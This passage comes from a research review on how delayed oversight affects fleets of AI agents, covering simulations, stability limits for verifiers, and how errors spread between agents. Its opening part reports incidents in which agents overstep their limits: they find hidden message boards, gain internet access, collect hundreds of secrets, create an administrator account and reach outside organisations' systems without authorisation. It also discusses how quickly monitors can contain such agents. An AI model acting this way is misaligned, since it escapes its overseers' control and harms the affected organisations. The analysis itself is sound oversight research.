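The delay may also have influenced later agents through training. The research model behind most of the attack was in training while agents had an unintended message board and internet access. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings, and that this probing and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication became more common over a training run. If OpenAI had dealt with the first message board in May, the agents running in July might have been less inclined to look for another. Slow review could therefore increase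 the number of violations as well as the harm from each, though nobody has tested this.

The incident offers little support for the oscillation view. A new message board appeared three days after responders took the old one offline. New runs had begun with similar tasks, and agents again found a way to communicate. This looks a little like the rebound in an unstable loop, but the agents weren't responding to a change in how strictly OpenAI enforced its rules.

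It is also uncertain how well the incident represents ordinary deployments. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the software and instructions it uses in its products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during this test. The incident shows how quickly exposure can grow once many capable agents start cooperating on something harmful, but not how often that happens in normal use.

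### Comparing the time to harm with the time to stop

Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, proposes checking whether an operator can respond fast enough by comparing the shortest observed time in which an agent causes harm with the time needed to raise an alert and stop the agent. Operators should measure both times under a realistic workload, with many agents running at once. If harm can come first, monitoring after the fact can limit the damage but can't prevent it.

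Raftari has proposed running such trials on a simulated company network with planted weaknesses, several families of models and no route to real systems, but has not done so. One hypothesis is that having a single person in command and fixed rules for when to stop would shorten the time between detection and containment.

On 19 July, for example, the alert came at 12:03. By 14:43, agents had gained access to 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets, and at 16:48 an agent created an administrator account. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, almost three hours after agents had reached the secrets, and deleted the account at 00:55 the next morning.

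OpenAI has since set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags something worrying. If staff can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they should pause the activity. An hour would have been fast enough to protect the secrets on 19 July. But on 11 July, only 26 minutes passed between the first internal data from Hugging Face and the appearance of its credentials on the message board. A one-hour response would have been too slow if that data had triggered the alert, but fast enough if the warning signs of the previous days had triggered it.

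The comparison uses the shortest time to harm, not the average, because one fast agent can be enough to cause harm. Suppose an agent looking for a way around its limits takes an average of ten hours to cause harm and is equally likely to succeed in any minute. If the overseer stops it after 12 minutes, the chance that it has already caused harm is about 2%. If 200 such agents start together and work independently, the chance that at least one has caused harm by then is about 98%, and the first success comes after an average of three minutes. A larger fleet therefore brings the first harm forward, and it can also delay review by lengthening the queue.

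Even after a system passes the test, more trials or a more capable model might reveal a faster route to harm. The test also measures how long it takes to stop an agent once an alert exists, but some violations produce no alert for months. Raftari describes an incident from January 2026 in which an early version of an Anthropic model reached real systems during a security test. Anthropic's first company-wide review left out some sessions and so missed the incident, which the company disclosed only in September.

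Some agents stop without help from an overseer. In May 2026, during tests by an outside evaluator, Google's Gemini model got into the systems of three real organisations without authorisation. Google said that the model stopped in all three cases. Stopping probably kept exposure much lower than it would otherwise have been, but, as Raftari points out, the model stopped only after gaining access.

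### When several organisations share the oversight

Stopping an agent takes even longer when its actions affect another organisation. In their August 2026 study for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues distinguish three levels of shared governance. At the simplest level, one organisation governs every agent and can act on the whole system alone. At the next, several organisations deploy agents in a shared environment under agreed rules, and none of them can control all the agents. In open environments, agents operate over public infrastructure with no central authority. At each successive level, individual organisations have less access to the controls that matter, and interactions between agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can prevent.

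OpenAI's test began at the simplest level, because OpenAI governed every agent. Once the agents reached the internet, Hugging Face could revoke their credentials and lock them out, but only OpenAI could shut them down, and it didn't know that it needed to. Seven days after the lockout, the two companies discovered that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. During those seven days, the agents took over OpenAI's own infrastructure.

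In a case like this, the delay includes the time it takes the affected organisation to find out who runs the agents, reach someone with the authority to stop them, and persuade that person to act. Faster internal review does not shorten any of these steps. Reid and colleagues warn that oversight can be overwhelmed faster than people can intervene. They identify who could act on each risk and where nobody can, but do not make policy recommendations.

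Regulators may be even slower. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the European Union's AI Act relies on intermittent oversight, which leaves authorities without suitable tools to intervene in agents' actions. They also think that agents will complicate the Act's division of enforcement between national authorities and the EU's AI Office, and could delay intervention further.

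## Whether learning agents are more or less sensitive to delay

Learning could make delay more harmful if agents discover that their overseer is slow and break the rule while punishment is still rare. But agents might also remember how the last quiet period ended and hold back, which would make delay less harmful. Itkin compared learning agents with simpler ones in a simulation and concluded that learning partly protects a population from delay. The learners coped better than one kind of simple agent once the delay reached a few steps, but it isn't clear that memory was the reason. Without any delay, the learners were the least stable agents he tested.

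### Itkin's simulation

The simulation has 240 agents in six communities of 40. On average, about four other agents influence each agent, three of them from its own community. At each step, every agent follows the rule, bends it or breaks it, which counts as an activity level of 0, 1 or 2. The agent then receives

reward = activity × (own benefit + 0.22 × neighbours' activity − cost of punishment, if punished)

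An agent therefore gains more from breaking the rule when its neighbours are breaking it too. Itkin's equation for a whole population, covered earlier, does not include this effect.

The overseer bases its punishments on a population-wide alarm figure that is Δ steps old, and the agents see a coarser version of the same figure.

Itkin gave the agents one of three ways to decide. Fixed agents follow the rule 65% of the time, bend it 27% and break it 8%. Reactive agents apply a threshold rule to the old alarm, their neighbours' activity and their own punishment state, but keep no other record of the past.

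The remaining agents use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each agent has a table that estimates how much reward, now and later, each action brings in each situation. The agents distinguish 36 situations, based on the level of the old alarm, the level of their neighbours' activity, whether the overseer recently punished them, and whether they connect different communities. With three actions, that makes 108 estimates. After each step, the agent corrects one of them:

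new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (reward + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation − old estimate)

Here 0.1 is the learning rate and 0.95 is the discount factor. If a punishment makes the result of an action 7 points lower than the agent's estimate, the estimate falls by 0.7. About a third of that drop remains after ten more corrections to the same estimate. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but 8% of the time it picks one at random.

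Itkin ran each combination of delay and agent type 50 times, for 500 steps each. He called a run a "runaway" if the share of rule-breakers exceeded 0.40 at any point in the last 250 steps. A runaway is therefore a run with at least one large spike, not one in which rule-breaking keeps growing. The average share over those 250 steps did not exceed 0.30 in any run.

The table gives the percentage of runs that ran away. The last column comes from a separate experiment with a sharper overseer.

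| Delay (steps) | Fixed, k = 10 | Reactive, k = 10 | Q-learning, k = 10 | Q-learning, k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% | 20% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% | 36% |
| 14 | 0% | 96% | 50% | 56% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% | 62% |

The reactive agents show the effect of delay most clearly. Without a delay, all 50 runs were stable. At a delay of two steps, 90% were stable, but at three steps 62% ran away. This is the overshoot described earlier, in which many agents break the rule at once while the delayed alarm is still low.

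The Q-learners' runaway rate rises steadily with the delay, with no sharp threshold. At a delay of 20 steps, its 95% confidence interval is 52% to 78%.

The result for fixed agents follows almost entirely from how Itkin set them up. On average, about 19 of the 240 break the rule at any step, with a standard deviation of about four, so a spike to 97 is practically impossible. Fixed agents that broke the rule half the time would have run away at every delay. The only reason fixed agents can't oscillate is that the overseer has no influence on them.

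### Sharper punishment and an overseer that learns

Doubling the sharpness from 10 to 20 nearly halved the critical delay in Itkin's equation but made little difference in the simulation, where the two Q-learning columns never differ by more than six percentage points. With 50 runs per cell, a difference of that size could easily be chance.

Increasing the sharpness, k, had more effect at lower values. With the delay fixed at 15 steps, 16% of Q-learning runs ran away at k = 3, 52% at k = 10, and 64% at k = 40. The share of stable runs fell from 70% at k = 3 to 26% at k = 10 and then stayed at about that level.

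This supports the prediction that abrupt enforcement makes delay more harmful, but a lower k also makes the overseer punish more when there is no alarm. With Itkin's alarm threshold of 0.72, an overseer with k = 3 still punishes at about 10% of its full rate when the alarm is zero. With k = 10, it punishes at less than 0.1% of that rate. Some of the benefit of a low k may therefore come from the overseer never fully stopping enforcement.

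In another experiment, the overseer was also a Q-learner. At each step, it chose how harshly to punish, from zero to 2.5 times the usual level, and it lost reward when agents broke rules and when it punished them. Like the ordinary overseer, it relied on figures that were six steps old.

| Overseer of the Q-learning agents | Stable | Oscillating | Runaway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant force | 36% | 32% | 32% |
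| Learned force | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Runaways fell from 16 to 10 runs out of 50, a drop of 12 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −5 to 29. Itkin suggests that a learning overseer may turn large spikes into milder oscillations, but treats the result as exploratory. The learning overseer could also punish harder than the constant one, so even a clear improvement wouldn't show that it had learned to deal with the delay.

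Mistakes about who broke the rule seem to be a separate problem from delay. In *Selective Control under Noisy Perception*, Itkin (2026) gave the overseer of a similar population a classifier that sometimes mislabelled agents. Delay and mislabelling did not make each other worse. Delay destabilised the population through the alarm, while mislabelling led the overseer to suppress useful agents that connected different communities and to spare dangerous ones. When the classifier wrongly flagged many innocent agents, a measure of this harm rose from 0.039 to 0.088, although the population's total useful output barely changed.

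### Does memory protect the learners?

Itkin thinks the Q-learners do better because their tables retain the effects of past punishment, which stops the learners from exploiting every drop in the alarm. This explanation is plausible, but there are reasons to doubt it.

Each agent sees the outdated alarm level that determines its risk of punishment, and a single agent in 240 has almost no effect on future alarms. An agent that had learned its situation perfectly would therefore break the rule when the outdated level was below some threshold and stop when it was above, much as the reactive agents do. Better learning could make Q-learners behave more like reactive agents. If so, Q-learners may be steadier here partly because they learn imperfectly.

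Itkin's own checks also show little sign that memory length matters. He repeated the runs with every combination of three learning rates (0.05, 0.1 and 0.2) and three discount factors. The effect of an old punishment fades about four times as fast at a learning rate of 0.2 as at 0.05, yet at a delay of 20 steps the runaway rate was between 65% and 75% for all nine combinations. If memory were the main protection, faster forgetting should have raised the runaway rate.

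A simpler explanation is that the Q-learners don't all move at once. A runaway needs at least 97 agents to break the rule in the same step. The reactive agents all respond to the alarm in the same way, so a change in it can move many of them together. Each Q-learner has its own table and sometimes acts at random. Giving the reactive agents a range of thresholds would test this explanation. Freezing the Q-learners' tables halfway through each run would test whether it matters that they keep learning.

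The comparison also depends on the length of the delay. With a delay of two steps or less, at least 90% of the reactive runs were stable. Only about 42% of the Q-learning runs were, even with no delay. The reactive agents would be the safer choice if review were fast enough.

The size of the gap is uncertain too. At a delay of 20 steps, raising the threshold for counting a run as a runaway from 0.30 to 0.50 lowers the runaway rate for reactive agents from 100% to 64%, though the order of the three agent types stays the same. On a denser network, 27% of the reactive runs were runaways even without any delay, probably because agents had more neighbours encouraging them to break the rule. The Q-learners still did better there at long delays. At 20 steps, 77% of their runs were runaways, while all the reactive runs were by a delay of eight steps. Itkin tested only one reactive rule, and he notes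 that other agents, such as those that copy one another, might respond differently.

### Why learners can oscillate without a delay

Without a delay, 10% of Q-learning runs ran away, which Itkin attributes to random noise. But many of the other runs oscillated, and Q-learners can oscillate without noise or an overseer.

In *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025) studied two Q-learners playing the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used in earlier sections (3, 0, 5 and 1). Each agent received its reward immediately and was more likely to choose the action with the higher estimated value. At one level of randomness in these choices, the agents could settle into a steady mixture of cooperation and defection if the discount factor was below about 0.75. Above that, they normally ended up in a permanent cycle.

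The cause is a delay inside the agents. A Q-learner corrects its estimate of an action's value only after taking that action, so its estimates for rarely taken actions are out of date. With the learning rate of 0.01 that Goll and colleagues used, halving the error in an estimate takes 69 corrections if the correct value stays the same. That is about 70 rounds for an action the agent always takes, but about 6,900 rounds for one it takes 1% of the time.

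A high discount factor makes this more serious because each estimate includes future rewards. Suppose the discount factor is 0.8 and the other agent never cooperates. The correct estimates are 4 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If the other agent starts to cooperate 27% of the time, the correct estimates rise to about 9.1 and 10.4. Defection is still only slightly better, but an agent that mostly defects will raise its estimate for defection much sooner than its estimate for cooperation. For a while, defection's advantage looks far larger than it is, so the agent cooperates even less. This leaves the other agent worse off, and the two eventually swap roles and repeat the process.

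The discount factor thus has the opposite effect here to the one it had in the deterrence condition, where more patience made cooperation easier to sustain. Caring about the future benefits an agent that already knows the consequences of its actions, but it also gives an agent that is still learning them more future reward to misjudge.

Itkin tried only discount factors of 0.9 or higher, so his runs can't show whether less patient Q-learners would be steadier. The 0.75 figure doesn't apply directly to his agents, because they play a different game and choose their actions differently. But internal lag is a plausible reason so many of the Q-learning runs were unstable from the start.

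Goll and colleagues also give a reason to be careful with short simulations. In one run, the two agents appeared to have settled on mutual cooperation, but after about two million rounds the cooperation broke down and they began to cycle. Zhao and colleagues, whose Q-learners had the same learning rate as Itkin's, waited at least ten million steps before measuring cooperation. Itkin's runs last 500 steps, so agents correct each estimate fewer than five times on average, though they will meet some situations far more often than others. He found that the average share of rule-breakers and its spread had stopped changing by the end, but estimates that agents rarely correct could still have been changing slowly.

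### Other ways of learning

Some learners lose more to delay than simpler ones do. For example, the optimistic methods described earlier become unstable in matching pennies with a delay of only one round. In Fujimoto and colleagues' simplified version of the game, players using these methods with that delay move away from equilibrium about as fast as players who make no predictions and face no delay, so the delay cancels the benefit of prediction.

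Differences between agents can matter as much as the learning method. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) simulated 2,500 agents that repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma with each other. Each agent had one probability of cooperating after its partner cooperated and another after its partner defected, and it adjusted both in the direction that raised its own payoff fastest. The simulation included no overseer and no delay.

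The population ended in constant defection when every agent learned at the same speed, but reached a forgiving form of tit-for-tat, with nearly the highest possible payoffs, when speeds varied around the same average. All the agents became less forgiving at first, but the slow learners were still likely to return cooperation when this stage ended, which made cooperation profitable again for the others. The mixed population could also recover after a disturbance, which Wolfe and Plotkin prove is impossible when all agents learn at the same speed.

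Itkin gave all his Q-learners the same learning rate. A population with varied rates might respond differently to delay, but neither study tested this.

### When the consequence itself arrives late

Unlike many real agents, Itkin's learners receive any punishment in the same step as the violation, so they lower their value estimate for violating the rule. An agent penalized later has to work out which of its actions the penalty was for, which is known as the credit assignment problem. If a Q-learner has gone back to following the rule when the penalty arrives, it may lower its value estimate for following the rule instead.

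*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) studied this problem with agents that gather berries. Each population had 12 agents, eight of which played together in each episode of 1,000 steps. Every agent had its own neural network and had to learn everything, including how to move, from the pixels around it. A berry was worth four points, but berries of one colour were poisonous. The poison took effect 100 steps after an agent ate one, and reduced the value of every berry it ate from then on to one point. The agent could not see that it had been poisoned.

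The agents could also fire a beam at one another, which cost the user 20 points and the target 35. The researchers compared three sets of rules:

- With no rules, the beam was only a way to lose points.
- With one rule, eating the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that ate one changed colour in the eyes of the others, and whoever hit it with the beam made a net gain of 15 points.
- With two rules, eating one kind of harmless berry was taboo as well.

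Without rules, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. With either set of rules, agents soon spent less time poisoned than those without rules. After the early stages of training, the groups with rules also earned more in total, even after subtracting the losses from punishment.

Impatience probably doesn't explain why the agents without rules failed. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, an agent that ate a berry every 20 steps would gain four points from a poisonous berry early in an episode but lose future rewards worth about six. Avoiding the poison was worthwhile, but the agents never learned to link the harm to the poisonous berry, because they ate many other berries before the harm began. The training method may have made this link even harder to learn. It processed experience in sequences of 100 steps, so a poisonous berry and its effect would rarely, if ever, appear in the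 same sequence.

A quick sanction teaches the agent a different and much easier lesson, that eating the berry tends to lose it 35 points soon afterwards. The agent doesn't have to discover that the berry is poisonous, because the researchers built their knowledge of the slow harm into the rule. In the software company, a weakened test might let through a fault that nobody notices for six months. A coding agent could hardly learn from a fault found that late, but it could learn from a reviewer who rejects the change the same day.

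The sanctions had to become reliable before the agents learned to avoid the taboo berries. The agents first learned to stop hitting innocent agents, and then to punish violators. Among the 15 populations with one rule, those that punished more in the first fifth of training tended to spend less time poisoned in the second fifth (a correlation of −0.79). Adding an apparently pointless second rule improved total rewards in the middle of training, which Köster and colleagues attribute to the extra practice agents got in punishing. With two rules, however, the correlation between early punishment and later poisoning was weaker (−0.39) and could have been due to chance.

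The study compared groups with and without sanctions but did not vary the delay before a sanction arrived, so it doesn't measure how late a sanction can come and still work. The researchers argue that agents learn slowly when punishment comes after a long delay, but they base this on earlier research on trial-and-error learning. The populations were also small, and the researchers set up the experiment so that agents gained from punishing violators.

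An agent may learn the wrong thing even from a penalty it can't miss. *NormGym* (2026), a test of whether agents can work out unstated norms, includes agents that use a neural network in place of a Q-learning table. Without penalties, the two versions completed the task in 100% and 98.3% of attempts on a familiar layout, but did so while following the norm in only 6.7% and 8.7%. With a penalty of 20 points for each violation and five for each collision, compliant success rose only to 8.0% and 12.7%, while task completion fell to 10.7% and 16.0%. Even when penalties are prompt, a norm about who may go first is harder to infer from them than the rule in Köster and colleagues' game, where an agent could avoid punishment by avoiding one colour.

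### What this suggests for language-model agents

None of the agents in these simulations is a language model, so any conclusions about deployed fleets are inferences.

A language-model agent that starts every task with the same model and no notes is close to a fixed agent across tasks. Late sanctions shouldn't make a fleet of such agents oscillate, because nothing from the sanctions carries over to the next task. Within a task, the agent could still be reactive if it can tell how strict the overseer currently is. Itkin's agents can read the alarm directly, but a coding agent would usually have to guess from weaker evidence, such as how many recent changes passed without comment.

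Notes could dampen or amplify the effect of delay, depending on what they record. An agent that reads that weakening a test led to a suspension has a reason to avoid weakening tests even when review seems lenient, while one that reads that reviewers are letting test changes through this week has a reason to exploit the leniency. If the fleet shares its notes, either message could reach all the agents at about the same time, which would remove some of the variety that may have kept Itkin's Q-learners from moving together.

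Language models might interpret late sanctions more easily than Q-learners do. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) treats a sanction as information that enters an agent's context and makes some behaviour less likely, rather than as a number subtracted from its reward. The information can also influence other agents that see or hear about the sanction. If this describes language models well, a late sanction can still discourage the right behaviour, provided the message identifies the act. An agent that learns only that it has lost its permissions would have to guess why.

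Removing an agent is different, because the agent may have no later chance to use what it learned. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), language-model agents read the norms in their prompts and can report one another. A removed agent receives no further reward. Such a removal can change behaviour only if agents anticipate it or learn from what happened to others.

Retraining has some advantages over learning step by step. The developer can wait until reviewers have finished with a task before training on it, so that each penalty is attached to the right action. Collecting many results before each update may also help. Goll and colleagues found that a version of Q-learning that does this, with very large batches, has a stable equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma at every discount factor. But retraining may change every agent in the fleet at once, and Itkin's equation became less stable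 when the population changed in larger steps. A developer could therefore penalize the right actions and still overcorrect the fleet, if the reviewed tasks date from a period when violations were much more common.

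## Whether late checking destabilises teams of language models

If the oscillation view applies to language models, a verifier that corrects too strongly for its delay should make a team's answers swing around the truth. Itkin calculated the limit on correction strength in a simple model of a team, then ran experiments with real language models. When outside code calculated late corrections and the models were prompted to follow them, most runs overshot the truth. In a larger study of factual questions, he couldn't determine whether delay made the team's errors more or less variable. Other researchers have found that when checking is late, false claims spread and become harder to recognise before a verifier sees them.

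Itkin published this work in June 2026 and revised it heavily on 16 September. In the June version, he concluded that delay does not cause oscillation in teams that answer factual questions with an evidence-based verifier. He has since withdrawn that conclusion and several others, and corrected an error in how his code counted delays.

### How strongly a late verifier can correct

In Itkin's model, every agent holds a belief about the same quantity, such as the number of tests in a codebase. An agent's error is its belief minus the true value, and it changes each round:

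new error = current error − pull of neighbours − gain × error δ rounds ago + bias

The pull of neighbours on each agent represents debate. The verifier needs δ rounds to look up evidence and reply, so it responds to the error from δ rounds earlier. The bias comes from faulty agents that keep arguing for a wrong value. A few agents, called correctors, have checked the evidence and always hold the true value, so they pull their neighbours towards it.

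The limit on the gain is easiest to find when all the other agents share the same error and have almost no contact with a corrector. They already agree, so debate changes nothing. Without a bias, this leaves the same rule as the hand calculation near the start:

e(t + 1) = e(t) − g·e(t − δ)

where g is the gain. As with the critical delay earlier, the limit comes from a swing of constant size, e(t) = cos(θt). In one round it changes by

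cos(θ(t + 1)) − cos(θt) = −2·sin(θ/2)·sin(θ(t + ½))

This has to equal the correction, −g·cos(θ(t − δ)). With the same quarter-cycle shift as before, the two sides match in every round if θ(δ + ½) = π/2. The limit is therefore

g = 2·sin(θ/2) = 2·sin(π/(4δ + 2))

Itkin proves that the loop is stable at every positive gain below this value and at none above it.

| Lag in rounds | Gain at which stability ends | Length of a full swing at that gain |
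|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 rounds |
| 1 | 1 | 6 rounds |
| 2 | 0.618 | 10 rounds |
| 5 | 0.285 | 22 rounds |

A verifier that checks without delay can correct by one and a half times the error and still bring the team to the truth, because each overshoot is half the size of the previous error. With a lag of two rounds, correcting by two thirds of the observed error destabilises the team. At longer lags, doubling the delay roughly halves the largest stable correction.

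Delay limits how accurate this team can be, even if it never oscillates. If faulty agents add 0.1 to everyone's error each round, the error settles where the correction cancels the bias, at 0.1/g, where g is the gain. That is 0.2 with a gain of 0.5 and 0.4 with a gain of 0.25. At a lag of five rounds, the gain has to stay below 0.285 for the team to be stable, so the lasting error can't fall below about 0.35.

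### How the network changes the limit

Debate removes some errors without help from a verifier. Suppose two agents exchange estimates, and each also receives corrections from its own verifier. If one estimate is 10 too high and the other 10 too low, the agents cancel most of the error by moving towards each other. If both are 10 too high, the agents confirm each other's mistake, and only the verifiers reduce the error.

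Itkin shows that any set of errors in the network is a sum of independent patterns like these two. Each pattern has a number *a*, the fraction of it that remains after one round of debate. When *a* lies between 0 and 1 for every pattern and the lag is at least two rounds, the pattern that fades most slowly sets the limit. At a lag of two rounds, the limit is

g = (√(a² + 4) − a)/2

which gives 0.62 when debate barely reduces the slowest pattern and 0.78 when debate halves it each round. A corrector in contact with an isolated group can therefore let the verifier correct more strongly.

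More debate doesn't always help. If agents respond to their neighbours so strongly that they overshoot, *a* becomes negative. At *a* = −0.5 and a lag of two rounds, the limit is only 0.5.

Late messages between agents can cause instability even without a verifier. In one of Itkin's examples, debate without delay removes about three quarters of an error each round. If agents respond to messages that are two rounds old, the same debate makes the error swing back and forth, and the swings grow by about 5% a round. When debate and verification have the same lag, the sum of their strengths must stay below the limit in the table. Itkin no longer claims, as the June version did, that equal lags are the worst arrangement.

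The analysis by patterns requires agents to influence each other equally. In many teams they don't, for example when a manager agent gives instructions to workers, or when a writer receives notes from a researcher but never replies. Itkin warns that his limits may not be safe for such teams.

### Where to put correctors

When an operator can use only a few correctors, Itkin's rule is to add them one at a time, each at the agent where it most reduces a total error. This total adds up the lasting error each agent would have if it alone were given a constant push away from the truth.

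Each corrector reduces the total by less when more correctors are already in place. Because of this, choosing correctors one at a time always achieves at least 63% of the largest reduction possible with the same number.

However, the total includes the error in the agent that receives the push but not the errors this agent causes in others, so the guarantee doesn't cover the team's overall squared error. It also leaves out the verifier's delay, so a placement that scores well may not be the one that best prevents oscillation.

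The rule's advantage over simpler ways of placing correctors may also be small. The June version tested the rule on three groups of five agents joined in a chain, with eight correctors. The rule cut the total from 9.1 to 2.3, while random placement cut it to 2.5 and choosing the agents with the most connections cut it to 2.9. Because correctors filled more than half of the positions, even random placement probably covered most of the network. Nobody has tested the rule on language models.

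### Language models following a late correction

Itkin's first type of experiment used eight questions with known numerical answers. Three language-model agents gave estimates and revised them over 21 rounds. In each round, a program took an agent's current estimate, subtracted half of the error from an earlier round, and showed the agent the result as a suggestion, along with its peers' estimates. The agents were prompted to follow the suggestion and their peers, and to use no outside knowledge.

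He ran each question three times, which gives 24 runs for each combination of model and lag. A run counted as an overshoot if the team's average estimate was clearly above the truth at one point and clearly below it at another.

| Model | Overshoot with no lag | Overshoot with a lag of five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0% | 96% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 100% |
| Phi-4 | 4% | 96% |
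| Gemma-4-12B | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0% | 58% |

The gain of 0.5 is well below the stability limit of 2 without a lag and well above the limit of 0.285 with a lag of five rounds, so the results are in the direction the theory predicts. But an overshoot isn't evidence of instability, since the stable loop in the earlier hand calculation overshot too. The runs were also too short to show whether the swings were growing, because a full swing at the limit of 0.285 takes 22 rounds.

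The models also didn't follow the program's suggestions exactly. For Qwen3.6-35B, the average estimate varied 4.8 times as much with the lag as without it. If the agents had followed the suggestions exactly, it would have varied about 80 times as much with the lag as without it over the same rounds. The agents must have damped the late corrections, added variation of their own when there was no lag, or both.

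In these runs, the indexing error made the program use figures one round newer than Itkin had intended, so the delays his files label as one round and six rounds were actually zero and five. The comparison at a gain of 0.5 still holds after this correction, but another June conclusion, that only a small gain combined with a short delay was stable, does not. A gain of 1.5 with the shorter delay had looked unstable, but with no lag it is stable.

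Another reason the figures are exploratory is that the planned comparison was impossible. The plan was to compare only runs in which the estimates moved by more than a set amount, but for two of the models, no run without a lag met this condition. Itkin reports all the runs instead, and on that basis five of the six models show significantly more variation at the longer lag.

### Why the correction rule matters

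The biggest weakness of the numerical experiment is that Itkin built the theory's correction rule into it. A program applied the rule, and the prompt told the agents to obey. The results show that language models can pass on a late correction from outside code, but not that a verifier which reads a claim, looks up evidence and writes a reply would follow the same rule.

There is good reason to think that late checking often wouldn't destabilise teams of language models, because a verifier can give the answer itself instead of an adjustment based on an old estimate. Suppose the true value is 100 and an agent's estimate is 140 when the verifier checks it. By the time the reply arrives, the agent has come down to 110. Itkin's program subtracts half of the old error of 40, which takes the agent past the truth to 90. If the verifier instead replies "the source gives 100", the reply is still right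 however much the estimate has changed. If the agent has already reached 100, the late reply is redundant but harmless.

Late corrections are more likely to cause overshoot when they ask for a change without giving a target, as in "Be more careful with tests." A coding agent that has already become more careful may become too cautious if it receives this comment late, because the comment doesn't specify how much care is enough. Itkin's model probably fits this kind of feedback better than it fits fact-checking.

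### The study of factual questions

Between 13 and 15 September 2026, Itkin ran a separate study in which the correction was a written reply. It used 400 questions, half from PsiloQA and half from TruthfulQA, two public collections of factual questions. Three copies of a model labelled Qwen 3.8 answered each question and revised their answers over 47 rounds, while four fixed peers kept giving wrong answers. Another copy of the model acted as the verifier, using a short passage of evidence that, for TruthfulQA, included the reference answer.

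The verifier responded either to the agents' latest answers or to answers that were five rounds older. The study ran each question once at each lag, producing 800 trajectories. Unlike the earlier experiments, it recorded every response.

Itkin wanted to know whether the share of agents giving a wrong answer fluctuated more at the longer lag. Agents often declined to answer, which made this hard to determine. The table gives the percentages over the second half of each run. Nearly all the remaining answers were ones he could not classify.

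| Questions | Lag | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsiloQA | 0 | 59.8% | 11.8% | 27.4% |
| PsiloQA | 5 | 61.2% | 11.1% | 26.7% |
| TruthfulQA | 0 | 78.1% | 7.8% | 12.8% |
| TruthfulQA | 5 | 79.1% | 7.8% | 11.6% |

Because a refusal to answer is neither true nor false, Itkin calculated the smallest and largest fluctuations in errors that were possible if each missing answer had been either right or wrong. The measure of fluctuation is a standard deviation that can't exceed 0.5. The average change from no lag to a lag of five could lie anywhere from −0.21 to +0.21 on PsiloQA and from −0.14 to +0.13 on TruthfulQA. Lag could therefore increase or reduce fluctuation, and asking more questions of the same kind wouldn't settle which, because the uncertainty comes mainly from the missing answers.

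A different measure, which counts refusals as not wrong, gives narrower intervals. The fluctuation in wrong answers rose by 0.003 on PsiloQA (95% interval −0.008 to 0.013) and by 0.002 on TruthfulQA (−0.005 to 0.009), so any increase on this measure was probably small. But Itkin chose the measure after seeing earlier results, and he classified thousands of disputed answers with a language model that had also been given overall results. He doesn't treat the finding as evidence that delay has no effect.

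Even a clear finding of no effect wouldn't contradict the theory, because the study didn't measure how strongly the agents responded to the verifier. If they removed less than 28% of the old error in each round, the theory predicts stability at a lag of five. The study also had no runs without a verifier, so it can't show how much of the fluctuation came from verification.

The June version had offered a theoretical reason why factual answers shouldn't oscillate. A factual answer can be wrong by some amount or exactly right, but it can't be more than right. An overcorrection would therefore stop at the truth instead of passing through it. This holds if nothing else pushes the agents towards error. With a constant bias it fails, as Itkin now shows with a simple example. Suppose the bias adds 1 to the error each round and the verifier subtracts the previous round's error:

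0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 1, 0, 0, 1, …

The error never falls below zero, but it repeats the same cycle every six rounds. Teams with persistently faulty members could therefore oscillate on factual questions too, though whether they do is still an open question.

### How far a false claim spreads before the check

Late checking can also fail because it corrects too little. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, placed an outdated notice about a data source in the instructions of the first agent in a team and tracked its spread. They tested six popular frameworks for building multi-agent systems, with three or four agents per team. In five of the six, every agent came to rely on the notice, even in some teams that included a reviewer. Where all agents could read one another's messages, this took no more than three steps.

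These teams had little reason to doubt the notice, since it came from the first agent's own instructions. When Xie and colleagues instead put a plain false claim into ordinary messages, the claim rarely reached the final result. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how fast a trusted error can spread than of how often a typical mistake spreads.

In two frameworks with a central manager, a claim that began with the manager reached every agent, while one that began with a worker reached only 10% to 16% of them. This supports checking a manager's claims first, whereas Itkin's placement rule does not account for how errors at one agent affect others.

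*From Spark to Fire* also fits a model of how claims spread. In a team of five where everyone reads everyone else, an agent with a claim passed it to each of the others with a probability of about 0.37 per round, so about 1.5 agents received it in the first round. Even if a verifier corrected each agent right after it passed the claim on, more agents would have the claim than before. In this model, only stopping the claim from passing between agents prevents the early growth. However, the researchers measured this probability with a meaningless codeword, which agents have no reason to question.

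Across 36 paired tasks in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026), adding links between agents increased the number that picked up an error directly from its source. In the 12 tasks where the researchers tracked the error's full spread, the total number of agents affected rose when each agent went from two neighbours to four, then levelled off.

Xie and colleagues argue that correction also gets harder with delay because agents build on the error. Corrections at steps 2, 4 and 6 came after the error had appeared in an average of 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 rounds of work, respectively. These counts reflect how much work may need repair, but they don't show that later corrections were less likely to succeed, since they would rise with delay even if every correction worked. The AI Village agents' long search for an invented contact list is more direct evidence of resistance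 to correction.

### How a false claim becomes harder to recognise

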